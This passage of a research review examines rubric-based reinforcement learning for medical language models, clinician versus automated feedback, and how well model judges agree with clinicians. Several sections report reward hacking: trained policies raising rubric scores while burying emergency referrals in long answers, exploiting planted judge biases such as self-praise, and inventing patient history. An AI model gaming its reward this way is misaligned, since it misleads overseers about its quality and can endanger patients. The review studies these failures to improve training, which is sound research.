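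Training changed the policy in line with these incentives. The policy met 42.5% of the criteria for including content, up from 27.6%, with the largest gain in safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%. It met 49.6% of the criteria for avoiding faults, down from 51.6%. Answers became almost three times as long and contained more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false had almost no relation to how many of the criteria for including content an answer met, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims.

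The judges without a rubric were still told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Many doctors would probably agree with that ranking, but the result partly reflects the instructions. The loss was also much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the average overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

### Higher coverage and worse decisions

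*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal and looks for its cause by changing the training. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with the usual weighted sum, running each main experiment with three random seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training judge, graded the trained model's answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. "Coverage" is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. "Appropriateness" is the score on a smaller set of consensus criteria about the main decision, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

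Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, and neither was used in training. A developer who reported only coverage could therefore have truthfully claimed that physician-written criteria confirmed the improvement. When the researchers repeated the runs and tested during training, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 of the 300 steps.

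The full text of one test prompt is "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which is that an emergency referral should not be buried in wordy text.

The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point, so the reward was barely sensitive to either the missing recommendation or the needless test.

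To find out which part of the setup was responsible, the researchers changed one thing at a time:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, length limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
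| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum plus one new criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Rewritten groups plus the new criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Length was an obvious possible explanation for the poor appropriateness scores, since training had made the answers about four times as long. Halving the length limit made them 42% shorter but hardly improved appropriateness. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may still have contributed. But the policies trained on rewritten groups wrote longer answers than the shortened ones and scored almost 10 points higher, so length can't be the whole explanation.

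Tripling the weight of the critical criteria didn't help either, nor did giving formatting and duplicate criteria zero weight, even though the short answer in the mini-stroke example would win if the referral were worth more than 16 points. One possible reason is that the trained policy often did include the referral, but thousands of characters into the answer. Such an answer would earn the points at any weight, because the rubric had no criterion for where the referral should go.

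The researchers varied the judge that measured the results, but not the one used in training. GPT-5.6-luna, a model from another company, ranked the policies in nearly the same order. When a model from the training judge's own family scored them, appropriateness also fell, but by only 8 points instead of 28. The direction of the result therefore seems fairly secure, but its size much less so.

### Criteria that must hold together

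Grouping the criteria raised appropriateness without reducing coverage. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose the first two criteria in the mini-stroke rubric form one group, worth 14 points, and the other four form a second, worth 16. The long answer no longer earns anything for mentioning a mini-stroke, because it didn't include advice to go to an emergency department. It still earns the second group's points and scores 0.53, against 0.47 for the short answer. The full method therefore also adds a failure clause to each group. If the second group fails whenever the advice would delay emergency care, the long answer scores zero.

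Grouping also changes what is worth learning. Under a weighted sum, meeting a criterion more often always pays in proportion to its weight, $w_i$. In a group with total weight $W$, if the criteria are independent, it pays in proportion to

$$W \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the policy's chance of meeting each of the other criteria in the group. Suppose the policy mentions a mini-stroke 90% of the time but sends the patient to emergency care only 10% of the time. Mentioning a mini-stroke more often then pays 14 × 0.1 = 1.4 instead of 4, while sending more patients to emergency care pays 14 × 0.9 = 12.6 instead of 10.

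The full method reached 36.8, still 17 points below the untrained model. Points from different groups still add up, so extra material can still raise the score, and answers remained about three times as long as before training. Policies do better when training keeps them closer to the original model. With the rewritten groups and a moderate penalty for drifting from that model, appropriateness was 48.0 and coverage was 30.5.

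Supervised training did better than any of the reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the model to imitate answers that each had the highest rubric score among six candidates. The model reached 66.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage, but its score on a medical licensing exam fell by 5.7 points. The rubrics seem to have been good enough for choosing among a few answers, and harmful only when a policy optimized hard against them.

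The effect of training on a weighted sum also varies by domain. On a more general measure of appropriateness, training lowered the score by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in ordinary dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

### Missing criteria or faulty addition

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to criteria missing from the rubrics, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to how the reward adds up the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues base their explanation on a pattern within training runs, where answers that met more inclusion criteria also tended to be longer and contain more false claims. They call this evidence correlational, and they did not train a policy on rubrics with more penalties.

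The second explanation has experimental support. Regrouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, so the method of combining them does matter. But regrouping also changed how the judge graded. It gave each group a single verdict under an instruction that all the criteria must hold, which may have made it stricter. The version with one overall score isolates the effect of combining even less well, because the judge can also deduct points for faults that aren't on the checklist. A cleaner test would keep the judge's separate verdict on each criterion and multiply the verdicts within each group.

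The same experiments also support the first explanation. Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points under the plain weighted sum, nearly as much as regrouping did. Adding it to the rewritten groups brought the total recovered to 17.1 points. The researchers point out that the new criterion covers almost exactly what the consensus criteria measure, so some of the gain comes from training directly on what is being tested. But a doctor who had read a few of the trained policy's answers would probably have asked for the same thing.

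The two explanations are therefore compatible, and either remedy can correct the mini-stroke rubric. With a 10-point penalty for advising a routine appointment, the short answer would score 0.60 and the long one 0.50. The two remedies together still left 11 of the 28 points unexplained.

Models graded the answers in both studies. Expert opinion shaped HealthBench's written criteria, and the researchers checked the graders against samples of expert verdicts. No clinician compared the answers from before and after training, so doctors might penalize the extra length less than the models did, or the extra errors more.

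### Credit for missing content, and other faults in the judge

Both studies trained on model-written rubrics. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found the same problem with HealthBench's physician-written criteria. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these criteria with either of two small judges, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

Much of the undeserved credit was for things the answer didn't contain. One patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer only said that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge passed it. To measure how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had correctly earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini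 still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. This is more worrying than Mahmoud and colleagues' error rates, although the result depends on GPT-5.5 having deleted all the relevant content.

Fan and Yoon's remedy has the judge score each criterion three times and uses the lowest score. The judge checks whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The method also rewords vague criteria and shifts weight toward criteria the policy keeps missing. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 13.0 for accuracy on HealthBench's hardest questions, compared with 10.6 after ordinary training on a fixed rubric. Rewording and reweighting contributed more than the evidence checks did. During training the method revised 45% of the physicians' criteria, so even expert-written criteria were often too loose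 for a machine to apply. These results come from one run per setting.

In real training, a judge's biases are hard to tell apart, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known ones. They gave a bonus on top of the rubric score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, and recorded when the policy began to exploit it. On HealthBench questions, the policy was exploiting a bonus for kind wishes by step 68 and one for particular words by step 91, but took 460 steps to exploit one for praising its own answer. It never exploited a bonus for an unusual format. Features that tended to appear in bad answers took longest to exploit, because those answers scored lower on the rest of the reward.

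The self-praise bonus did the most harm, leaving the policy at 36.1% on HealthBench, compared with 42.8% for the untrained model and 47.4% for the model trained without any planted bias. Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to estimate when hacking began by comparing early and late answers in the training logs. Across six runs, its estimates were off by about 20 steps on average, while monitors that looked at one step at a time missed three of the six. But the planted features all appear in the text, so these results don't show whether the agent would notice that emergency referrals had become harder to find.

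A more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better policy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that give each criterion a yes or no with judges that rate it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings, taking the majority view of three stronger models as correct. Yet ratings led to the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, probably because they produced fewer ties, which give GRPO no training signal. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the more accurate judge was clearly better. Zhang and colleagues' policies were small, however, and their final test was itself a rubric score, so it could have missed the kind of harm that appeared on the consensus criteria.

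### Does it matter who writes the rubric?

The medical rubrics in both main studies came from RubricHub, a collection that models generated from reference answers. Neither study repeated its training with rubrics written by physicians, so the two studies show the collapse in appropriateness only for model-written rubrics.

Direct comparisons mostly find small differences. Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written rubrics roughly matched physicians' own when the model had a reference answer. They also tried one fixed list of general criteria for every question, which did worse because it missed criteria specific to each question. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) had more success with general criteria. They condensed HealthBench's physician-written criteria on health data into 29 reusable ones and had a model pick those relevant to each question. They report that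 policies trained this way performed about as well as policies trained on physicians' criteria for each case. This method still relies on criteria written by physicians, but developers can reuse them instead of paying for new ones for each question.

Experts can stay partly involved by revising rubrics that a model drafts. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 111 physicians did this for 7,034 medical questions. Three physicians first chose between two answers to each question, and all three agreed on only 55% of the questions. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric to fit the majority's choice, one physician proposed corrections, and another checked them. About three-quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round. Training a 4-billion-parameter model with the resulting rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's hardest questions from 5.2% to 22.9%, though the unedited drafts might have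 produced some of that gain.

The whole effort took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about five and a half minutes and $2.16 per question. If those hours cover all the steps, each of the five or more physician tasks per question took about a minute, compared with the 1.9 minutes a lawyer typically needed for one comparison in *JudgmentBench*. Physicians working this quickly could catch a wrong dose or an obvious gap, but would probably miss a subtle omission.

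Lyu and colleagues report that many of the physicians' edits to drafts went beyond facts and concerned safety, communication and what a particular situation called for. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared human-revised rubrics with model-written ones on 200 tasks. The two gave broadly similar scores, but the human-revised rubrics were generally stricter. This was apparently because people had tightened vague or overly permissive criteria, which leave a judge room to add its own interpretation.

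Models can also write more useful criteria than people do. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a small model wrote criteria to guide the revision of creative and other open-ended writing. With the newest writing model tested, texts revised using these criteria scored 0.864, compared with 0.838 for texts revised using human-curated criteria. The criteria guided only one revision, so the experiment did not test whether a policy would learn to exploit their weaknesses over thousands of training steps.

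Rubrics may also become less useful as models improve. Tkachenko and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested whether model-written rubrics still separate good answers from bad when a stronger model writes the answers. This matters if experts are to spend time correcting the rubrics. A more immediate problem is that the medical comparisons rely mainly on model-graded HealthBench scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that a score of this kind rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by half. Two policies with equal HealthBench scores could therefore differ in whether they send the right patients to hospital.

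## Clinician feedback compared with automated reward

The rubric experiments did not use clinicians to score the policy's answers during training or to compare its answers from before and after, though they could have helped with both. Clinicians have now compared medical models' answers in several large blinded studies, but training on clinicians' reactions to a policy's own outputs is still rare, even in work described as preference training.

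### How a doctor's reaction becomes a training signal

A doctor can rate the four answers about the sore knee, and her ratings, such as 0.4 for A and 0.9 for D, can serve as rewards. But doctors differ in how strictly they rate, so developers more often ask which of two answers is better. They can also ask for a ranking, as *Large language models linking traditional Chinese medicine knowledge and clinical practice* describes. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons.

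In the standard method, which *PrivMedChat* (2026) sets out for medical dialogue, a reward model $r$ learns from these pairs to score the preferred answer $y_w$ above the rejected answer $y_l$. The usual formula for the chance that a doctor prefers $y_w$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x$ is the question. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then raises the policy's average score, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times its divergence from a reference copy.

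Direct preference optimization (DPO) does the same job without a separate reward model. The policy that best balances score against penalty multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Substituting this expression into the first formula therefore lets us adjust the policy directly until the doctors' choices become likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.3, and D is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference copy, while A is half as likely. D's implied lead over A is 0.3 × log 4, or about 0.42, which corresponds to a 60% chance that a doctor prefers D.

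A weakness of this method is that only the gap in likelihood between the two answers counts. The gap can widen even when both answers become less likely, as long as A, the rejected answer, falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that no doctor has read.

Doctors can also edit answers. If a doctor changes A's open-ended full dose of paracetamol to a short course, the original and edited answers form a pair. Everything before the edit is identical and cancels, so the training signal comes from the dosing advice, which even the expert-written checklist had missed. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes collecting such pairs from everyday care, where clinicians accept, reject or modify an AI system's recommendations. Pairs from clinicians who seemed more skilled would count for more, and the reward would change monthly as patients' outcomes became known. That would give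 graders the feedback on outcomes that they usually lack. However, busy doctors may accept some recommendations without much thought.

A comment such as "ask about the swelling before you name a painkiller" concerns the order of a consultation, which a rating of the final answer would not capture. Dou and colleagues made an early attempt to use such feedback in 2024. According to Murphy and Saenz, Dou's team used feedback on the diagnostic process to construct preferences for multi-turn medical dialogue.

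### Preference training with few clinicians' preferences

In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared supervised training, which imitates good answers, with the same training followed by DPO. They used two small models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). The table gives the results for Llama. An F1 score of 1 means perfect labeling.

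| Task | Source of preferred answers | Untrained | Supervised | Supervised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should reply to a patient's message (F1) | One physician | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Whether the message is urgent (F1) | The same physician | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Open-ended exam questions | Exam key | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| Summaries of hospital notes (1 to 5) | GPT-4 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
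| Recognizing urinary infections (F1) | Physicians | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

DPO improved results on every task except recognizing infections, where a simple written rule decides the answer and supervised training had left little room for improvement. The pattern was the same for Mistral, except that DPO did not improve its results on urgency. DPO also took two to four times as much computing time.

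DPO's gains on patient messages did not come from additional clinician feedback, because it used no expert judgment that supervised training had lacked. Each message had two possible labels, and the rejected answer was the one the physician had not chosen, so the gains show that DPO learned more from the same labels. The same physician also labeled the test messages, so the score measures agreement with one doctor. The study left out ambiguous messages, on which expert judgment might matter most. None of the five tasks had a clinician choose between two answers written by the model.

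Other work described as preference training uses even less clinical input. *Decoding large language models for radiology* describes a project that used DPO, with preference pairs curated by GPT-4, to stop a model from inventing references to earlier scans. Physicians working with Lyu and colleagues did choose between answers, but other models wrote the answers, and the physicians' choices affected the policy only through rubrics.

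Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, came closest to a direct comparison. Using 8,201 patient records from a Chinese hospital, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model to imitate the treatment decisions in the records, along with model-written reasoning. They then trained one copy further with DPO and another with GRPO. The GRPO reward checked four fields against the record: the type of infertility, the assisted-reproduction method, the drug regimen and the starting dose.

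Average accuracy on the three categorical fields was 76.7% after supervised training, 76.0% after DPO and 77.1% after GRPO. Two specialists, both co-authors, then compared the supervised and GRPO versions on 100 cases without knowing which was which. They rated the supervised version slightly higher for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08 out of 5) and for the feasibility of treatment (4.21 against 4.09), but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When asked to pick the best response, they favored the supervised version over the GRPO version in 66% of head-to-head comparisons.

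Liu and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox", in which training raises accuracy while lowering clinical quality. The evidence for both effects is weak. GRPO's lead in accuracy was less than half a point, and the preference for the supervised version came mostly from one of the two specialists, who favored it 77.5% of the time, compared with 54% for the other. GRPO also produced slightly fewer responses with unsupported content, 15% against 18.5%.

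The specialists' feasibility ratings were almost unrelated to whether a response matched the record. For the supervised version, they averaged 4.23 when the dose matched exactly and 4.19 when it did not. Several doses may have been defensible, or the specialists may have mainly judged whether the plan was coherent. Either way, a policy trained on their ratings would have learned little about choosing the recorded dose, which training against an answer key rewards directly.

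The study can't show whether clinician feedback beats automated reward, because its DPO pairs matched recorded decisions with the model's own responses, and no clinician expressed a new preference for training. The specialists also did not review the DPO version. Under DPO, the share of responses that named at least one correct initial diagnosis fell from 87% to 41%. With a second pass through the data, accuracy on the assisted-reproduction method fell from 75% to 12%. DPO rewards only the gap between preferred and rejected responses, which may partly explain these drops.

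### What blinded clinicians preferred in ResidencyRL

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project at Google, provides the best evidence for automation. It trained Gemini 3.5 Flash with GRPO on about 57,000 simulated patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the cases and graded each consultation, and Gemini 3.5 Flash also played the patient. In one case, a woman with swollen lips mentions "a blood pressure pill" but names it only if the policy asks directly. The pill is lisinopril, which can cause dangerous swelling of the face and airway.

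The grader is given the patient's full file, including the facts the patient is told to withhold, so it can penalize a policy for missing the lisinopril even if it has no more clinical skill than the policy. An automated reward can therefore teach a policy which questions to ask, provided that a person or a model put the important facts in the file.

The reward for a consultation is

$$R = \frac{2d + 3m + h + c + n + s}{3} - \text{penalties}$$

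where the six scores, each from 0 to 1, cover diagnosis ($d$), management ($m$), history-taking ($h$), communication ($c$), written notes ($n$) and conversational style ($s$). The penalties subtract 3 points for a contraindicated action and 2 for inventing clinical information, up to a total of 3. A consultation that scores 0.9 on everything earns 2.7, and a contraindicated drug reduces that to −0.3. Small merits therefore can't make up for a dangerous mistake, as they did in the mini-stroke rubric.

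Liévin and colleagues then had board-certified physicians compare the trained and untrained versions on 97 clinician-designed cases. The physicians did not know which version they were reading. Both versions ran inside a system of prompts and tools that experts had tuned for the untrained one.

| Quality | Preferred trained | No preference | Preferred untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 87.6% | 2.1% | 10.3% |
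| Safety of the management plan | 42.3% | 54.6% | 3.1% |
| Natural conversation | 47.4% | 49.5% | 3.1% |
| Empathy and tone | 29.9% | 61.9% | 8.2% |

The trained version's largest advantage was in gathering information, where the physicians favored it in 90.7% of cases. Their ratings showed no significant difference in freedom from hallucination (p = 0.229). On a scale from −2 to +2, the average rating favored the trained version by 0.07 (95% interval −0.06 to +0.21), so a substantial loss of accuracy is unlikely.

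This outcome is very different from that of the rubric experiments, where training made answers longer and less accurate. It shows that automated scores can produce large improvements that doctors recognize. The penalty for invented information and the complete patient file may both have helped, but the base model was also much stronger, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

The physicians, however, judged only transcripts, without patient outcomes. In one case, a 64-year-old man had lost his speech twice that morning, probably because of a mini-stroke. The untrained version sent him to emergency care after one round of questions, then recorded a medical history he had never given. The trained version took a history over about ten turns before sending him. The reviewing physician preferred the fuller history, and inventing one was clearly a serious fault. But a transcript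 can't show how many questions are worth asking before an emergency referral.

In a separate blinded review, oncologists found that the trained version repeatedly asked several questions in one turn, which they thought could overwhelm someone facing a possible cancer diagnosis. The listed scoring criteria do not include this fault. The reward also deducted points once a consultation reached 30 turns, which may have encouraged the policy to combine questions, although the simulated patients answered only the first.

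### The psychiatric intake trial

Google's second trial replaced the simulated patients with people. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to train a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to conduct a first psychiatric interview. Thirty-two psychiatrists then played patients in 60 scenarios, each talking to both the trained and the untrained version. Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which version had produced them.

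The trained version scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs (76.7%). Psychiatrists rated its list of possible diagnoses as appropriate in 68.3% of encounters, compared with 33.3% for the untrained version. Its average score across 18 clinical skills was 3.04 out of 5, up from 2.32, where 3 is "satisfactory" and 4 is "favorable". It invented clinical details in one encounter, compared with five for the untrained version, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

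Treatment was the weakest part. The trained version recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 46.7% of encounters, up from 26.7%, and recommended something inappropriate in 11.7%. The reward did score treatment, so the shortfall can't be explained by leaving treatment out of the reward. Schmidgall and colleagues suspect that the small model lacked the necessary knowledge. The treatment plans attached to the training cases may also have been faulty, because a model wrote them and no clinician reviewed them individually. Clinician feedback would help much more with faulty plans than with missing knowledge.

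The trained version's median consultation took 60 turns, compared with 8 for the untrained version, and the trained version's longest took 165. With simulated patients, it had needed a median of 16. Its reward penalized consultations of 30 turns or more, but simulated patients disclosed what was needed so quickly that the penalty rarely applied. Sixty turns might take an hour, which is not unusual for a first psychiatric appointment, though some patients would probably stop typing before then.

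The psychiatrists could also have scored interviews higher because they were longer. Schmidgall and colleagues found no significant correlation between the extra turns and the gain in score (0.18, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.43). This only partly addresses the concern, because it tests whether more extra turns brought a larger gain and could miss a general preference for any interview much longer than eight turns.

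### Where the automated scores and the clinicians parted

Schmidgall and colleagues also had the training grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score the psychiatrists' 60 pairs of transcripts and then new consultations with simulated patients on the same scenarios. The standardized advantage in the table is the trained version's average gain divided by how much that gain varied between scenarios.

| Patient | Grader | Standardized advantage of training |
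|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 |
| Psychiatrist | Model | 1.48 |
| Model | Model | 2.11 |

All three evaluations show that training helped, but the advantage is three times as large in the fully automated evaluation as in the psychiatrists' evaluation. Some of the increase probably comes from a more consistent grader. Using simulated patients also increased the gain itself, from 0.21 to 0.34 on the grader's 0-to-1 scale.

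The automated grader was much worse at identifying individual cases where training had not helped. It favored the trained version in 55 of the 60 pairs, including all 14 in which the psychiatrists had not. It agreed with the psychiatrists on 41 pairs, while a grader that always chose the trained version would have agreed with them on 46. The gain measured with simulated patients on each scenario had almost no correlation with the gain the psychiatrists recorded (0.09). A developer could use these automated scores to choose between the two versions, but not to identify the patients for whom the better version works less well.

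Some of this disagreement must come from noise in the psychiatrists' scores. Only one psychiatrist scored each transcript, and different psychiatrists scored the two transcripts in a pair, so a difference in strictness could have reversed a pair's result. The study provides no way to estimate how often that happened.

The grader and the psychiatrists also differed on rapport. Across 127 simulated interviews, the grader's scores improved most for alliance and communication, rising from 0.321 to 0.827. Ratings from the psychiatrists who read the human transcripts showed statistically significant gains in all 18 skills except fostering the relationship. But the psychiatrists who had played the patients reported that the trained version built rapport in 76% of encounters, compared with 56% for the untrained version. Rapport may be easier to judge when taking part in a conversation than when reading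 its transcript.

*ResidencyRL* reports a milder version of the same problem. The automated score rose by a median of 0.61 points in the 85 cases where physicians preferred the trained version, and by 0.31 in the other 12. The increase was smaller where physicians did not prefer the trained version, but checking only whether the score rose would have missed most of their objections. Liévin and colleagues think that training against similar scores caused this bias toward the trained version.

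### What experts still did

Neither project removed experts altogether. They did their work before and after training:

| Stage | *ResidencyRL* | Psychiatric intake |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring criteria | Largely adapted from established clinical rating scales | The same, extended for psychiatry |
| Training cases | Written and checked by models | Written and checked by models, within a structure that clinicians designed |
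| Scores during training | A model | A model |
| Test cases | Clinicians designed 299 telehealth cases, and specialists wrote 300 cancer cases | 54 psychiatrists validated 127 scenarios |
| Patients in the human trial | A model | 32 psychiatrists |
| Blinded judgments | Physicians and oncologists | 15 psychiatrists |

For the psychiatric project, two more expert panels, initially of 16 and 14 members, agreed on lists of safety risks and relationship skills. Schmidgall and colleagues used these lists to build 256 difficult test cases. The trained version still failed to recommend sufficiently urgent care in 12.9% of these cases, down from 30.5%. The automated part of each project was the repetitive middle stage, in which a grader scored every consultation across tens of thousands of cases. Of the five levels of expert involvement, both rewards are closest to expert-written criteria.

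### The comparison that is missing

Both trials compared a trained model with its own untrained version. The 87.6% preference for the trained version is evidence that the automated training worked, but it doesn't show whether training on clinician feedback would have worked better. Comparing win rates across studies wouldn't help, because the base models, cases and judges all differ.

No published experiment appears to have trained the same medical model once with clinician feedback and once with automated reward at equal cost. Equal spending would give the two versions very different amounts of feedback. If a physician took two minutes to compare two short answers, the $15,173 that Lyu and colleagues spent on physicians' work would buy about 19,000 comparisons at the same hourly pay. At the tenth of a cent per answer reported in *Autorubric*, the same money would buy about 15 million automated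 scores. If a physician needed half an hour to read and compare two long consultations, it would buy only about 1,260 comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

An equal-cost experiment would help a developer decide how to spend a budget, but it would not show whether doctors notice anything the automated grader misses, because a difference in the amount of feedback could hide a difference in its quality. A second experiment could test this directly by having a clinician and a model judge each choose the better answer from the same pairs, written by the policy. Two copies of the policy would then train on those pairs with the same settings, one using the clinicians' choices and the other using the judge's. Their training data would differ only where the clinicians and the judge disagreed. Ye and colleagues similarly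 compared two answer keys on the same questions. A third copy, trained on the judge's choices with clinicians correcting a small share of them, would test a cheaper mixture.

The judges would have to be clinicians who had supplied no feedback. Otherwise, the copy trained on clinicians' choices could win because it had learned its judges' tastes. The trial would also need to be larger than the existing ones, since the gap between two trained versions is likely to be smaller than the gap between trained and untrained. A standard test needs about 195 pairs without ties to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%. With 60 pairs, it would reliably detect only a preference of about 68% or more. The trial should count missed emergencies and wrong doses separately from overall preference, because a few of them could matter more than a small difference in preference.

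## Automated graders checked against clinicians

Google's training grader for psychiatric interviews often disagreed with the psychiatrists about individual cases. Many other studies have compared model judges with clinicians, and most report agreement, kappa or AUC.

### Agreement, kappa and AUC

Suppose a clinician and a model judge each read 1,000 answers to patients' questions and mark every answer as safe or dangerous (the numbers are invented):

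| | Clinician: dangerous | Clinician: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: dangerous | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Judge: safe | 40 | 940 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge and the clinician agree on 950 of 1,000 answers, yet the judge missed 40 of the 50 dangerous ones. A judge that marked every answer safe would also have agreed with the clinician on 950. Because most answers are safe, a judge can miss most of the dangerous ones and still show high agreement.

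Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. The formula, as Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, give it, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if the clinician and the judge each kept the same rate of "dangerous" verdicts but assigned them at random. The clinician marks 5% of answers dangerous and the judge 2%, so $p_e$ is 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.932, and kappa is only 0.26. The judge that marks everything safe gets a kappa of 0. By a common convention, values above 0.6 count as substantial agreement.

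Some judges give a score instead of a verdict, so the number of answers they flag depends on the cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't require a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. For a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the AUC is $(1+J)/2$, where J is again the share of safe answers that pass minus the share of dangerous ones that do. The judge in the table passes 98.9% of safe answers and 80% of dangerous ones, so J is 0.19 and the AUC is 0.59.

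### Where judges match clinicians

The best-known favorable result comes from HealthBench, whose creators at OpenAI compared their model grader with physicians. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched the physicians on all 34 of HealthBench's consensus criteria. The comparison did not cover the benchmark's more numerous detailed criteria. Judges may do worse on those, since Fan and Yoon found that small judges often credited content the answer no longer contained.

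Judges also do well on narrow tasks. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, ten models voted on whether a clinical summary contained a given fact. Their majority vote agreed with that of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. For summaries from a second system, the models' kappa was only 0.02 higher than a single physician's. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge and physicians sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.85). In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a judge decided whether diagnoses were correct, and a physician agreed with it in 96.5% of 200 cases.

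*Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in health care, argues that these judges approximate clinicians when the task concerns an observable property and the rubric is explicit. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models and a panel of people assessed replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The kappa between the models' majority vote and the human consensus was 0.97 for whether the reply lacked a referral, which a reader can observe directly, but 0.34 for a criterion called "embellishes", which presumably means adding to the user's delusion.

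A larger review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), covered 134 studies. In those that compared an LLM judge with people, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially by task.

An automated grader can't be expected to agree with clinicians much better than clinicians agree with one another, so the most useful studies report both levels of agreement. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* reports both for answers to questions about eye conditions, and *SycoEval-EM* (2026) reports both for whether a model gave in to pressure from a simulated emergency patient. The table gives the kappas.

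| Study | Judgment | Compared with | Judge | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* | Fact present in summary | Majority of seven physicians | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| *SycoEval-EM* | Model gave in to patient | One clinician | 0.94–0.96 | 0.94 |
| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | Accuracy | One doctor | 0.75–0.79 | 0.66 |
| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | Completeness | One doctor | 0.44–0.47 | 0.57 |
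| Philipp and colleagues | Exam answer correct | Consensus of physicians | 0.69 (best of nine) | 0.71 |
| Williams and colleagues | Eleven qualities of advice | One clinician | 0.22 (average) | 0.32 |

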